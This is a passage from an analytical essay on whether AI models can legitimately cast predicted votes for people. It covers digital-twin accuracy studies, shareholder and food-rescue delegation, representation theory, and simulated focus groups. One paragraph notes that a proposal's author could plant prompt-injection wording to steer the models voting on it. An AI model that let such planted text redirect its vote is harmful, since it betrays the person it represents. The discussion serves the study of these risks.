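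The other 83 may have been satisfied, but the opinions may have owed more to the language model than to the users. Opinions that agents wrote on their own had an average similarity of 0.745 (out of a maximum of 1) to others in the same discussion, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words, though nearly all the agents had substantial notes on their users. Opinions based on longer notes were no more distinctive. The gap in similarity is only suggestive, because just 33 opinions came from interviews and users who sit through an interview may have more unusual views to begin with.

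Correcting the notes also changes less than a user might expect. The agent's later opinions will reflect the correction, but similar opinions it has already submitted elsewhere stay as they were until she finds and edits each one. Low and colleagues point out that this gets worse the more active the agent has been.

Rights can matter even when people don't use them. A citizen who never writes to her representative is still represented, and knowing that she could write, or vote for somebody else, helps keep the representative honest. A Habermolt user's silence is harder to interpret, because she may never have seen what the agent wrote. We could learn more from her silence if the site recorded which opinions she had read and left unchanged.

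Company voting might be a better place to try such representatives, according to Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*. Many small investors own shares through mutual funds, whose managers vote on their behalf. Some funds now let investors choose among a few ready-made voting policies, but only 2% of those eligible joined a trial by the fund company Vanguard. Fulay and colleagues propose giving each investor a language model that uses her stated preferences and her answers to open-ended questions. For each proposal, the model estimates the probability p that she would support it. The fund multiplies p by her share v of the fund's money and adds up the results for all investors:

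support = v₁p₁ + v₂p₂ + … + vₙpₙ

A fund could weight each investor's modelled probability of voting yes by her share of the fund, add the results, and either split its votes in that proportion or cast them all with the majority. It could also round each probability to a yes or a no before adding, which can reverse the result. Suppose three investors own 60%, 25% and 15% of a fund, and their models give probabilities of 0.55, 0.10 and 0.20. The weighted sum is 0.385, so a fund that casts all its votes with the majority votes against the proposal. With rounding, the first investor's 60% counts entirely in favor, and the fund votes for it. Approving her own model doesn't mean an investor has approved either method of counting.

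Under the proposal, investors would receive a notice of each vote with the model's reasons, and could correct the model if it got their views wrong. Fulay and colleagues consider it fundamental that people can authorise a representative and hold it to account. So far they have offered a design and a research agenda, but no experiment.

They also hope that the models will eventually predict how an investor would vote if she had much more time and knowledge. Such predictions are as hard to check as those of Leike's wiser simulated people. They are also hard to correct, because an investor who changes the model to match what she thinks now loses the benefit of the extra knowledge.

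### What people choose to tell a representative

People also shape their models by what they leave out. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, analyze this as a game between two people, Alice and Bob, who are planning a weekend activity. Each has an AI representative and decides how much to reveal to it. A single number, θ (theta), stands for a person's true preference, for example how quiet an activity they would like. The representative starts from an assumption μ (mu) about people in general and, on average, learns

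λθ + (1 − λ)μ

where λ (lambda) rises from 0 to 1 as the person reveals more. The joint decision is the average of what the two representatives have learned. Each person wants to minimize the squared distance between that decision and their own preference, plus the cost of revealing information. This cost rises ever more steeply and becomes infinite at full disclosure.

Chen and colleagues prove that neither person will reveal everything, which follows almost directly from the infinite penalty for doing so. Their more interesting result is that people who disagree reveal more than people who agree.

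A small example shows why. Set μ to 0 and use the cost function from the paper's simulations, −ln(1 − λ). If Alice's preference is 3, she goes on revealing information until the gain from a little more disclosure equals the cost:

3 × (3 − decision) = 1 / (1 − λ)

Suppose Bob's preference is also 3. They will reveal the same amount, so the decision is 3λ, and solving the equation gives λ = 2/3. The decision is 2, although both wanted 3, because each saved some effort by relying partly on the other. Now suppose Bob's preference is −3. The decision will be 0 by symmetry, and the equation gives λ = 8/9. Both reveal more because each is trying to stop the other from pulling the decision away, and the decision is the same as if they had stated their preferences in full.

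The system replaces whatever a person withholds with its assumption about people in general. In this model, that leaves people worse off if they agree with each other but differ from the assumption, as a like-minded minority might. They may still be better off using AI representatives if deciding in person takes enough effort. In the example where both people want 3, the effort of a meeting would have to exceed about 2.1 for each person, measured on the same scale.

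Someone who thinks accuracy is enough would call the result of 2 an error. Those who require authorisation can accept it, because Alice and Bob chose to say less and knew the system would fill in the rest. They can also accept tactical answers, as we accept tactical votes in ordinary elections. The game covers withholding but not lying, though someone could gain by lying when a system averages people's answers. If Bob truthfully reports −3, Alice could report 9 and bring the average to the 3 she wants.

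Lee and colleagues doubt that participants could manipulate a system like theirs, because each model plays a part in many decisions that nobody can predict. They are probably right, but the same unpredictability would also make it hard for people to foresee their models' effects when they approve them.

### Questions nobody foresaw

The food-rescue participants checked their models more thoroughly than most people would, but all 50 comparisons they used involved the same eight factors. The researchers had left out the type of organization because it might have suggested the race, sex or age of its clients and biased the answers. The models therefore could not distinguish a food pantry from an animal shelter with the same figures, and one of the original participants worked at an animal shelter. People who had seen a graph of how each factor counted in their model could reasonably approve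 its votes on any new mixture of those factors, but it is much harder to say that they approved its vote on whether food should go to animals.

A defender can answer that people give open-ended mandates all the time. ExxonMobil now offers its small shareholders one that involves no AI. They can sign up for a standing instruction to vote with management, either on all matters or on all except contested board elections and certain major corporate actions, according to Willkie's *Shifting from Manual to Automatic* (2025). US rules normally limit such an authorisation to the next annual meeting, but in September 2025 staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission said that they wouldn't recommend action against the program. Arnold & Porter's *SEC Confirms No Enforcement Recommendation for the Exxon Mobil Retail Voting Program* (2025) reports that the staff relied on safeguards including annual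 reminders and a right to override the instruction at any meeting. Two shareholder groups asked the commission to reconsider. One of them objects, in As You Sow's *Shareholders Ask SEC to Reconsider ExxonMobil Program Locking in Pro-Management Vote* (2025), that the program would cast people's votes for management at all future meetings until they opted out.

A shareholder who signs the Exxon instruction doesn't know what questions will come up, but she knows how her shares will vote on all of them. Someone who approves an individual model doesn't know how it will vote on a new kind of question. She approves it on the understanding that it will predict her correctly, which nobody has checked for questions unlike the ones she answered. The manager who preferred his handwritten rules was closer to the Exxon shareholder, because he was willing to follow his rules whatever the result. A person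 can probably authorise a rule further into the future than she can authorise a prediction of herself. A defender might add that she would surely have agreed to let the model handle the new question too, but that is hypothetical consent, and on this view her actual consent is required.

Voters also give human representatives open-ended mandates. A legislator who campaigned on taxes may have to vote on a war, and hardly anyone thinks the vote is invalid because the war didn't come up in the campaign. Voters chose a person to use her judgment, and they can question her about the war before and after the vote.

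A model's owner could test it on a thousand invented cases before approving it, which is more questioning than any candidate would accept. But a legislator can notice that a case is unusual and ask people about it before she votes. She can do this even if nobody prepared her for the case, for example when she learns that the food pantry's refrigerator is broken. An individual model will pause for human input only if somebody has designed it to do so and to detect the cases that need it.

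*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* investigates another weakness of language models, prompt injection, in which someone plants wording in a text to change how a model behaves when it processes that text. Someone who writes a proposal might use this to steer the models that vote on it. A person who approved her model based on how it handled ordinary proposals hasn't agreed to let it vote under that kind of influence.

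Replacing a legislator means choosing somebody with different judgment. A person can retrain or withdraw her model, but a new one may well run on the same software and repeat the same mistakes. Withdrawal also has to come in time. *Delegation Rights* proposes that withdrawal should stop any pending action, which would work for a shareholder vote announced weeks ahead. But the food-rescue algorithm makes its recommendations in about five seconds, and donated food can't be recovered once people have eaten it.

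The greatest advantage of human representatives may be that many people watch each of them. A legislator acts for thousands of voters, including journalists and political opponents who have strong reasons to look for her mistakes, and voters who pay no attention benefit from this scrutiny. An individual model acts for one person. If that person doesn't check it, probably nobody will, and on Habermolt more than 90% of users never made a correction. Asking a random sample of people how they would have voted could spread the work of checking, but it would mostly reveal errors in the system as a whole rather than in one person's model.

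A narrower mandate would avoid some of these difficulties. A person could authorise her model to vote on listed subjects for a fixed period and refer everything else back to her. Habermolt's agents already stay out of discussions that their notes don't seem to cover, although the same software makes that assessment. In the food-rescue system, the dispatcher can catch unusual cases. But every question referred back takes up some of the time the model was supposed to save. A charity that places 100 similar donations a day might have to refer only a few, but a legislature would save much less time because many bills raise something new.

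## The case that no model can cast a person's vote

People who think that no model can cast a person's vote see voting as an act that has an effect under a set of rules, and even a perfect forecast of an act isn't the act. An employer may know on Wednesday that a worker will resign on Friday, but he can't stop her pay because of that forecast. Until she hands in the letter, she is free to change her mind or ask for a raise. Once she hands it in, her job ends whether or not anyone predicted it. *Que la IA no vote por ti* ("Don't let AI vote for you"), a Spanish newspaper column (Bollero, 2026), counts voting among the tasks that belong to us and shouldn't be transferable.

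This view lets a machine carry out a person's choice but not make it. Someone who votes on a touchscreen has voted, and so has the Exxon shareholder who signs an instruction to back management, because in both cases a person made the choice. If rater A authorises a model, A has appointed it to decide about the milk. Its decision may be good, but A still hasn't voted on the milk, and recording the decision as A's vote hides the fact that the model made it.

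### The power that a vote carries

Kolodny (2014), in *Rule Over None II*, bases the case for democracy on social equality, the idea that citizens should relate to one another as equals, rather than on giving people what they want. A ruler who knew all his subjects' wishes might satisfy those wishes better than any election could, but he would still be their superior. If Kolodny is right, a vote matters because it gives each person an equal share of power, and measuring how accurately a model predicts people's votes can't show whether they have that share.

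A common way to measure a voter's power is to suppose that everyone else votes by coin toss and calculate how often her ballot would change the result. Among the food charity's three raters, A's ballot matters when B and C disagree, which would happen half the time. Once models replace the raters, each rater's power over the day's decision falls to zero, because nothing the raters now think can affect it. They are still equal to one another, but somebody else can change the result.

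Suppose the designer switches from measuring nearness in miles to measuring it in driving time, and roadworks cut Q's nearness score from 0.9 to 0.45. B's model now gives P 1.3 and Q 1.2, while C's gives P 1.2 and Q 0.975. Both predicted votes move to P, which wins unanimously. Driving time may well be the better measure, but the designer has switched two votes without any rater changing their mind, whereas B could have switched at most one.

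The raters did have some influence, since their practice answers shape every later count. But they gave those answers without knowing which decisions they would affect, and they can't save their influence for a question they care about. The builder chooses the features or the underlying language model, decides when to refit, and often picks the questions. Even supporters of the idea see a danger in this control. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* acknowledges that how companies and others govern language models can lead to manipulation and capture. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) accepts that AI proxies won't work if they are biased towards the views of the corporation that built them.

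A builder can abuse this position without tampering with anything. *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on when political parties may use simulated focus groups, describes the temptation of "results shopping", or commissioning simulations until one gives the desired answer. Suppose that small changes in wording and settings give each simulation a 10% chance of favoring the party leader's plan. If the runs are independent, twenty of them have an 88% chance of producing at least one favorable result. The leader could then publish only a favorable one, but can't repeat a real election until it gives the desired outcome.

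The best reply to this argument is that companies already use pooled reward models to decide things without anyone's vote. A company that trains a chatbot on everybody's comparisons has all the powers of the builder described above, and it leaves no individual votes to inspect. If it kept a separate model of each rater and published the count of predicted votes, it would at least have to explain itself when it went against the result. This is a good reason for such a company to adopt predicted votes. But it doesn't show that the raters would then hold the power, because the company could predict their votes accurately and still make the decision itself.

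People who value equal influence also have to explain why they accept legislatures, in which a few hundred people have far more influence than everyone else. Landa and Pevnick (2018), in *What Could Justify Representative Democracy*, argue that equality alone can't justify representative government but can help determine which form of it we should accept, for example by requiring one person, one vote and an equal opportunity to hold office.

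A group could put similar constraints on individual models. It could give every member one model with equal weight, and elect a board to control the models' features, refitting and software. If the members can dismiss the builder, much of the power returns to them as a group. The argument from power is therefore a strong objection to builders the raters don't control, including the companies that train chatbots, but it doesn't prove that no model could ever vote.

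### Standing for a person and acting for a person

A more basic objection draws on the political theorist Hanna Pitkin's distinction, in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), between standing for people and acting for them. As *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* explains, a picture represents its subject by standing for it, while elected politicians represent their voters by acting for them. A model of an individual rater is more like the picture. Fitting it to more answers improves the likeness, but a better likeness doesn't give a portrait the authority to act for its subject.

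Good representatives may not resemble the people they act for. Pitkin imagines attending a financial conference on behalf of Jones, who is bad with numbers. Jones would despair at having to make a decision and probably get it wrong, but his representative surely has no duty to do the same. A perfect model of Jones would make his mistake. According to *Political Representation*, a summary of Pitkin's account, a representative should act in people's interest and respond to their wishes, but should be neither an independent expert nor a mere errand-runner.

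Voters, too, do more than report preferences. Suppose the three raters meet on the day the milk arrives. Someone mentions the broken refrigerator and tries to talk B into supporting P. B might agree, or might refuse to choose between P and Q and demand that the milk go to R. A could then ask B to justify this. A language model could also respond to the news, and a designer could add an option to abstain. But A would then have to persuade software instead of B, the person A disagrees with. Predicted abstentions also put no pressure on anyone, whereas a boycott works because real people withhold their cooperation.

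The point about justifying a vote applies to some votes more than others. Legislators and board members often vote in public and have to defend their choices. In national elections, the ballot is secret so that nobody can force voters to explain themselves, and many never do. They still share responsibility for the government they chose, but a defender of models can fairly say that this responsibility is slight.

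Predicted votes also create confusion about who did what. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) discusses systems that model a particular person's thinking and may act in that person's name. In one of its invented cases, a designer called Maya has a digital twin that answers her messages and commits her to deadlines she would have questioned. A message Maya wrote, one labeled as her twin's, and one the twin drafted and she approved all mean different things to a colleague. Bonagiri and colleagues warn that better imitation makes people more likely to mistake the twin's output for Maya's endorsement. Similarly, if the charity's minutes record B's predicted vote for Q as one B cast, they are false, even if B would have voted that way.

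Defenders can again point out that elected representatives regularly vote on questions their voters never saw. AI Frontiers notes that voters give politicians coarse signals on a few big issues and rely on the politicians to extrapolate the rest. A model trained on one voter's views could have much more information about what that voter wants. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* adds that elections make people choose between bundles of policies. Someone who prefers one party's tax policy and another's school policy can't vote for both, but a personal agent could support each proposal separately.

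These are real advantages, but a legislator casts her own vote. The official record lists her name, not her constituents' names, and she doesn't claim to be doing what each of them would have done. Under some theories of representation, she shouldn't even try to. Edmund Burke, as Pitkin reads him, thought political representation was about people's interests, which exist whatever anybody thinks of them. A Burkean politician needs good judgment more than an accurate picture of public opinion. At the other extreme, a delegate follows her constituents' instructions, but they haven't given any on a new question.

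An individual model fits neither description, but Pitkin mentions a position in between, in which the representative does what he thinks his constituents would want until they instruct him, and then obeys. A model that its owner can overrule does roughly this. It still needs authorization and accountability, which make up formal representation in Pitkin's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* explains. B can authorize a model but can't shame it or make it fear for its job, so some person or company has to answer for its mistakes.

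The comparison with legislators therefore supports treating a model as B's representative, but not treating its output as B's vote. This matters for counting votes because three people whose models run on the same company's software may get something closer to one judgment counted three times, whereas three people who appoint three politicians get three separate judgments.

### What people would say and what is right

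Some researchers use predicted votes to find out what a machine ought to do, which is a different question from what people want. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, objects to using the Moral Machine answers this way. In machine learning, a benchmark is a dataset with a score for how well a program performs on it. If the Moral Machine answers are the benchmark, a car scores well by choosing as most people did, and survey answers take the place of moral facts.

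Suppose that 80% of people would spare a young pedestrian rather than an old one. A car that always spares the young will match 80% of their answers. A car that tosses a coin, because its makers believe every life counts equally, will match only 50%. The benchmark rates the coin-tossing car as less ethical, although nobody has given an argument against its makers' view.

LaCroix calls this a category mistake, because philosophers don't use dilemmas to collect correct answers. In a 1967 article about abortion, Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one. Few people have strong prior opinions about trolleys, so the example let readers think about the underlying issue with less bias. Philosophers then change the details until people's intuitions change and ask what made the difference. The result is a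 conditional claim that if people have certain intuitions, a particular principle would explain them. A survey showing that most people would divert the trolley doesn't establish whether they should.

Someone who thinks there are no moral facts might answer that social acceptability is the closest thing we have to them. LaCroix accepts that the survey data would be the right tool for measuring acceptability, but objects that researchers often present a measurement of opinion as a measurement of ethics. A carmaker could do the same by advertising a car as "ethical" because its behavior matches survey results.

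This problem affects live votes as much as predicted ones, just as a bias shared by most raters does, so LaCroix's argument gives us no reason to prefer a person's vote to a model's. Members of a club may be entitled to settle the club's affairs badly, so their vote can bind them even when it is a mistake. If a predicted vote lacks that authority, its defender might say that we should follow it anyway because it is likely to be right. Given LaCroix's argument, the defender would then need separate evidence that the raters judge such matters well.

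The most practical reply is that many decisions would otherwise be made without consulting anyone. Someone has to program the car, and ignoring the survey doesn't make an engineer's choice morally right. If nearly everybody would be appalled by a certain choice, the engineer should know that before writing the software, but can take the survey seriously without having to follow the majority.

### Where advice becomes a decision

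None of these arguments rules out predicted votes as advice. Someone who receives advice keeps the power to reject it and remains responsible for the choice. Nobody has to pretend that the raters voted, or that their predicted opinions are correct. Novelli and colleagues defend a rule of this kind for political parties, which is that simulations may inform decisions but not authorize them. How much contact with real people they require depends on what the party is trying to do:

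| Purpose of the simulated focus group | What the party needs |
|---|---|
| Brainstorming inside the party | Simulated people are enough, even ones that a language model invents |
| Limited, reversible choices, such as drafting answers to common questions | Simulated people based on real data, preferably corrected by a quick check with humans |
| High-stakes uses, such as paid advertising | Simulated people checked against humans, then live groups or experiments before anything goes out |
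| Learning how voters form their views in discussion | A group of real people, whatever the stakes |

Suppose a party simulates swing voters' reactions to three campaign messages. Message A comes first, B comes second, and C attracts little interest, so the party drops C. It then tests A and B on real voters, who respond more strongly to B, so it promotes B. In an interview in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), Novelli gave an example of a decision that a party shouldn't base on a simulated group, which was whether to enter an alliance.

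But advice can settle some matters even when a person has the last word. In the example, no real voter saw message C, so the simulation alone eliminated it. The food-rescue dispatcher sees only twelve recipients, so the one ranked thirteenth will rarely get the donation, even if the dispatcher would have preferred it. A busy dispatcher may also accept the first name on the list without thinking. An organization could check for this by recording how often people depart from the predicted result and by sometimes showing them options that the models ranked low. If nobody ever departs from it, the predictions may be excellent, or people may be approving them without thinking.

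Another useful test is what happens when a person does nothing. A proposal on the Canton of Geneva's public consultation site *What role should artificial intelligence play in democratic processes?* describes digital twins that would vote in citizens' place. Before each vote, the twin would send its owner a message explaining how and why it will vote, and she could correct it. If the vote counts even when she doesn't reply, the twin has decided, but if it counts only after she confirms it, she has voted on the twin's advice, perhaps without much thought. Given how few people corrected their agents on Habermolt, the two designs would probably produce very different numbers of real votes, even if they used the same software and message.

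A prediction can influence how people are treated before anybody makes a formal decision. Bonagiri and colleagues imagine a patient, Diego, whose clinic simulates his reactions to possible treatments. Diego says that involving his family would be harmful, but the model predicts otherwise. His therapist might see his disagreement as a symptom the model had predicted, when it should be a reason to correct the model. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that simulated people and publics should supplement participation, not replace it. At a minimum, when someone can answer for himself, his answer should take priority over a prediction of it.

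Simulated opinions can also reach the public as if they were real. In March 2026, the news site Axios cited a figure showing that most people trust their doctors and nurses. The figure came from Aaru, a company that surveys AI-generated personas, and Axios didn't initially label it as simulated (New Statesman, 2026). That claim may be true and harmless, but Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University, told Karpas that she worries about leaders who learn from AI what the public thinks and then reflect it back to the public. If people adjust their views to match, later surveys of real people may seem to confirm the simulation.

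Novelli and colleagues describe a slower way that advice can become a decision. A simulation takes hours while a human focus group takes weeks, so busy strategists will tend to choose the simulation. After several campaigns, the party may have few people left who are practiced at interpreting what real voters say, and nobody able to contradict the models. The researchers recommend having separate teams commission and interpret simulations, giving someone the authority to demand another simulation or a human group, and requiring external audits when the stakes are high.

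Even for self-driving cars, predicted votes could serve as advice to regulators long before any crash. A legislature could examine Noothigattu and colleagues' averaged weights, reject some, such as the weight on social status, and enact the rest as a rule. The car would then follow a law that identifiable people had voted for and could repeal. Legislators could use the models to help write that law without having to claim that 1.3 million visitors to a website had cast a vote.

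## How well individual models predict answers to new questions

Anyone who would count predicted votes because they are accurate needs evidence that they are. Accuracy also matters to people who require authorisation, or who would accept predicted votes only as advice. Most of the recent evidence comes from digital twins, which are language models that are each given extensive data about one real person and asked to answer as that person would. Researchers ask the person and the twin the same questions and compare their answers.

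### What counts as a good score

Suppose ten members of a food charity vote on three proposals. The first passes by 8 votes to 2, the second passes by 7 to 3, and the third fails by 9 to 1. A model with no information about any individual could predict the majority answer for all ten members each time. It would match 8 + 7 + 9 = 24 of the 30 votes, for an accuracy of 80%, but it would get all six dissenting votes wrong.

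An accuracy of 80% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how this majority-answer baseline scores on the same questions. The baseline scores 50% on questions that split people evenly. It scores nearly 100% when nearly everyone agrees, so even an excellent individual model can hardly do better on those questions.

People don't always give the same answer when asked the same question again later, so we shouldn't expect a model to match their answers perfectly. The rate at which they do give the same answer is called retest agreement. If it is 80% and a model scores 78%, the model predicts people's answers about as well as their own later answers do.

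Retest agreement is a useful benchmark, but a model's accuracy can exceed it. Suppose a rater says yes to a question 90% of the times she is asked it. Any two of her answers agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), but a model that always predicts yes is right 90% of the time. This leaves open whether such a rater has a settled view to predict.

### Two-hour interviews with 1,052 people

The most encouraging results come from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), a study that built digital twins of 1,052 US adults. The November 2026 version uses Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic.

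Each participant talked for about two hours with an AI interviewer, which asked for their life story and their views on subjects such as race. They then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes and circumstances. They also took a personality test and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

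The researchers gave the language model different amounts of information about each person, always withholding the answer it had to predict. They also dropped 27 GSS questions that closely matched questions in the interview, which left 150:

| Method of prediction | GSS answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Twin given a short paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
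| Twin given age, race, gender and politics | 60.4% |
| Twin given the person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Twin given the interview | 69.4% |
| Twin given both the interview and the survey answers | 72.8% |
| Smaller model, also trained on other participants' answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Twins that had only demographic information did barely better than predicting the majority answer for everyone. Adding the interview and survey answers closed about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and retest agreement (13.5 of 20.2 points).

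Researchers often divide a twin's accuracy by retest agreement, which in this case gives 92%. The majority-answer baseline would score 75% on the same scale, even though it predicts the same answer for everyone.

The smaller model scored 75.2% after learning from other participants' answers to the same questions it had to predict. A charity could sensibly do something similar by polling some members on a new proposal and predicting the rest, but a system that votes without asking anybody doesn't have that option. Opus 5.5's 72.8% is the better guide to such a system, because Opus had no access to other participants' answers. The smaller model's gain also depended on detailed personal data. When the researchers trained it on demographics alone, it scored only 62.2%.

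A charity might not need the full two-hour interview. When Park and colleagues randomly removed 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

### Choices that cost money

The predictions were much less accurate for the economic games. In one game, a participant receives some money and decides how much to share with a stranger. In others, participants decide whether to trust or cooperate with someone who might take advantage of them. Park and colleagues put every choice on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how far the predictions were from the actual choices.

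The demographic twins missed by 0.27 on average, and the twins with both the interview and the survey answers missed by 0.29. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have missed by 0.28, so neither kind of twin clearly improved on that. People's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. The smaller trained model missed by only 0.24, but it did so by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

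Within a single game, the interview-based twins were better than the demographic ones at predicting which participants would give more than others, but no better at predicting how much each person would give.

Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake. This could make predicted votes inaccurate, since a member who speaks warmly about helping poorer neighborhoods may still vote against a higher membership fee to pay for it.

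Three of the researchers have since co-founded a company that develops simulations of human behavior, but they designed the study and collected the data before then.

### Nineteen studies on other subjects

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave their twins a harder test. They used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of more than 2,000 Americans who each answered over 500 questions, mostly about personality, reasoning and economic preferences. Olivier Toubia and the dataset's other creators had reported that its twins predicted held-back answers with 72% accuracy, which was 88% of the rate at which participants gave the same answers when asked again. But they hadn't checked how well demographics alone predicted those answers.

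Peng and colleagues invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring by algorithm, online privacy, political donations and the sharing of misinformation. The studies had 1,784 participants in total and produced 164 outcomes to predict.

Many of the answers were ratings, so the researchers gave partial credit for near misses:

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between the two answers) / (range of the scale)

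If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. The researchers also calculated a correlation for each outcome, which measures whether people who gave higher ratings than others had twins that did too. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
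| Random answers, no language model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The 500 answers improved accuracy by 0.002 over demographics, a difference small enough to be chance. The correlation improved more, but at 0.20 it is still weak. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

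Correlation can improve even when accuracy doesn't. Suppose two people with similar demographics give ratings of 2 and 4. Twins based on demographics predict 3 for both, so each is off by one point. Twins based on the full data predict 3 and 5, so each is still off by one point, but the predictions are in the right order.

Ranking people correctly is valuable, but a voting system also has to predict whether each person's rating is high enough for a yes vote, so whether the ranking helps depends on the cutoff. If a rating of 4 or more means yes, the real votes are no and yes. The full-data twins get both right, while the demographic twins get one wrong. If only a 5 means yes, both people vote no. The demographic twins then get both right, while the full-data twins get one wrong.

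### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues looked for patterns in the twins' mistakes and described five.

The first is insufficient individuation, meaning the twins are too much alike. On a scale from 0 to 1, their answers differed from the real people's by 0.252 on average, but from those of a language model with no personal data by only 0.175. The twins' answers also varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes.

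Stereotyping means relying too heavily on demographics. The twins given over 500 answers differed by just 0.132 from the twins given 14 demographic facts, so most of what made a person unusual had little effect on the predictions.

The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. This difference in accuracy between groups is called representation bias.

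Ideological bias pushes answers in a particular direction. The twins were more accepting of hiring algorithms than the real people were, more supportive of regulating hidden fees, and more willing to pay taxes to improve healthcare. In a vote on a health tax, errors of that last kind would all favor the tax.

Finally, hyper-rationality means that the twins' answers reflect more knowledge and better reasoning than the people they model have. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, saw this in newer models tested on the Twin-2K-500 data. When people guess the number of African countries, a number they have just seen tends to sway them, but several models nearly always gave the correct answer, 54. When asked about a vaccine that carries some risk, about 45% of people typically refuse it. With five of the models, between 0.2% and 9.4% of the twins refused.

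The vaccine example is a warning for anyone who wants to use predicted votes in public health. A model that predicts consent from people who refuse is wrong about them, even if someone thinks their refusal is a mistake.

Park and colleagues tested for versions of all five distortions. They compared twins that had little information with twins that had both the interview and the survey answers:

| Distortion | Little information | Interview and survey answers |
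|---|---|---|
| Insufficient individuation | Matched a generic model 75% of the time and the person 61% | Matched a generic model 64% of the time and the person 73% |
| Stereotyping | Leaned towards the demographic prediction by 15.6 points | Leaned towards the person by 3.6 points |
| Representation bias (accuracy gap between education groups) | 6.9 points | 2.7 points |
| Ideological bias (lean on partisan questions) | Very slightly liberal | Almost none |
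| Hyper-rationality (shift towards the choice that earns the most) | 0.042 | 0.043 |

The richer data clearly reduced the first two distortions but did not reduce hyper-rationality. It also narrowed the accuracy gaps by education and income, although the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points. The result on ideology is less informative, because there was hardly any partisan lean to remove and the test didn't cover attitudes such as trust in technology.

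Park and colleagues also found that attitudes correlated more strongly with left-right position among the twins than among the real participants. The average correlation was 0.26 for the participants, 0.57 for the demographic twins and 0.38 for the twins with the most data. A conservative who supports stricter gun laws, or a liberal who opposes abortion, is therefore at particular risk of being assigned the vote of a more typical conservative or liberal.

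### Why the studies seem to disagree

In September, Gupta (2026) reported in *AI agents aren't ready to replace humans in behavioral research* that digital twins don't yet replicate the views of the people behind them. Two months later, Park and colleagues' new results with Opus 5.5 gave the opposite impression. The difference may not be due to Park's twins having more information, because Peng's twins had over 500 answers per person and still showed all five distortions.

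A better explanation is that Park's twins had more relevant information. To predict one GSS answer, they could use the same person's answers to other GSS questions, some of them very similar. For example, a twin predicting someone's view of sex before marriage had access to that person's view of sex between teenagers of 14 to 16. The interviews also helped, because they contained direct answers to about one GSS question in ten and some basis for working out the answers to about four more in ten.

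Peng's twins had to predict opinions about hiring algorithms from answers to personality tests and reasoning puzzles, which may not have contained the information they needed. To check this, the researchers trained an ordinary statistical model separately for each outcome, using the same 500 answers plus up to 650 people's real answers to the question being predicted. Even with these extra answers, the correlation between its predictions and the remaining people's answers stayed below 0.29.

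Zhang and Ma found more direct evidence that relevance matters. When they predicted people's answers to a personality test, using only the most relevant background information worked nearly as well as using all of it, while using demographics alone worked less well.

The questions in the two studies also differ in how familiar they are to the language model. GSS results have been public for decades, so a model may have learned how Americans usually answer before it receives any data about a particular person, whereas many of Peng's questions were new. In one of Peng's experiments, the twins did not show the usual human tendency to stay with the default option. They showed it strongly in a famous version of the same experiment, probably because the model's training data included descriptions of that version.

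Differences between the language models explain less than one might expect. Park and colleagues had earlier used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Opus 5.5 raised the accuracy of the demographic twins from 56.2% to 60.4%, and of the twins with the most data from 68.3% to 72.8%, so the benefit of personal data stayed at about 12 points. Peng and colleagues mainly used GPT-4.1 but also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and none of their setups had an average correlation above 0.232. They didn't test Opus 5.5, which might do somewhat better on their questions.

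Some of the disagreement is only about how to measure success. Suppose the three raters at the food charity rate three proposals from 1 to 7, and a model gives everyone the average rating:

| Proposal | A | B | C | Model's answer for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a refrigerated van | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Deliver outside the city | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Close on Sundays | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

By Peng's formula, the model has an accuracy of 0.89. Across proposals, its ratings correlate with the raters' at 1.00 for A, 0.98 for B and 0.87 for C. The model reflects that all three raters like Sunday closing least and like no proposal more than the van. But it can't predict who likes a given proposal more than the others do, because it gives the same answer for everyone.

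Correlations across questions are therefore usually much higher than correlations across people. Park and colleagues compared each person's five personality traits with those of their twin and reported a correlation of 0.86. On the same measure, the demographic twins scored 0.73 and people's own retest scored 0.95. Peng's 0.20 is a correlation across people on a single outcome. Zhang and Ma calculated both kinds for the same twins and found that most correlations across people were below 0.30, while those across questions were medium to large.

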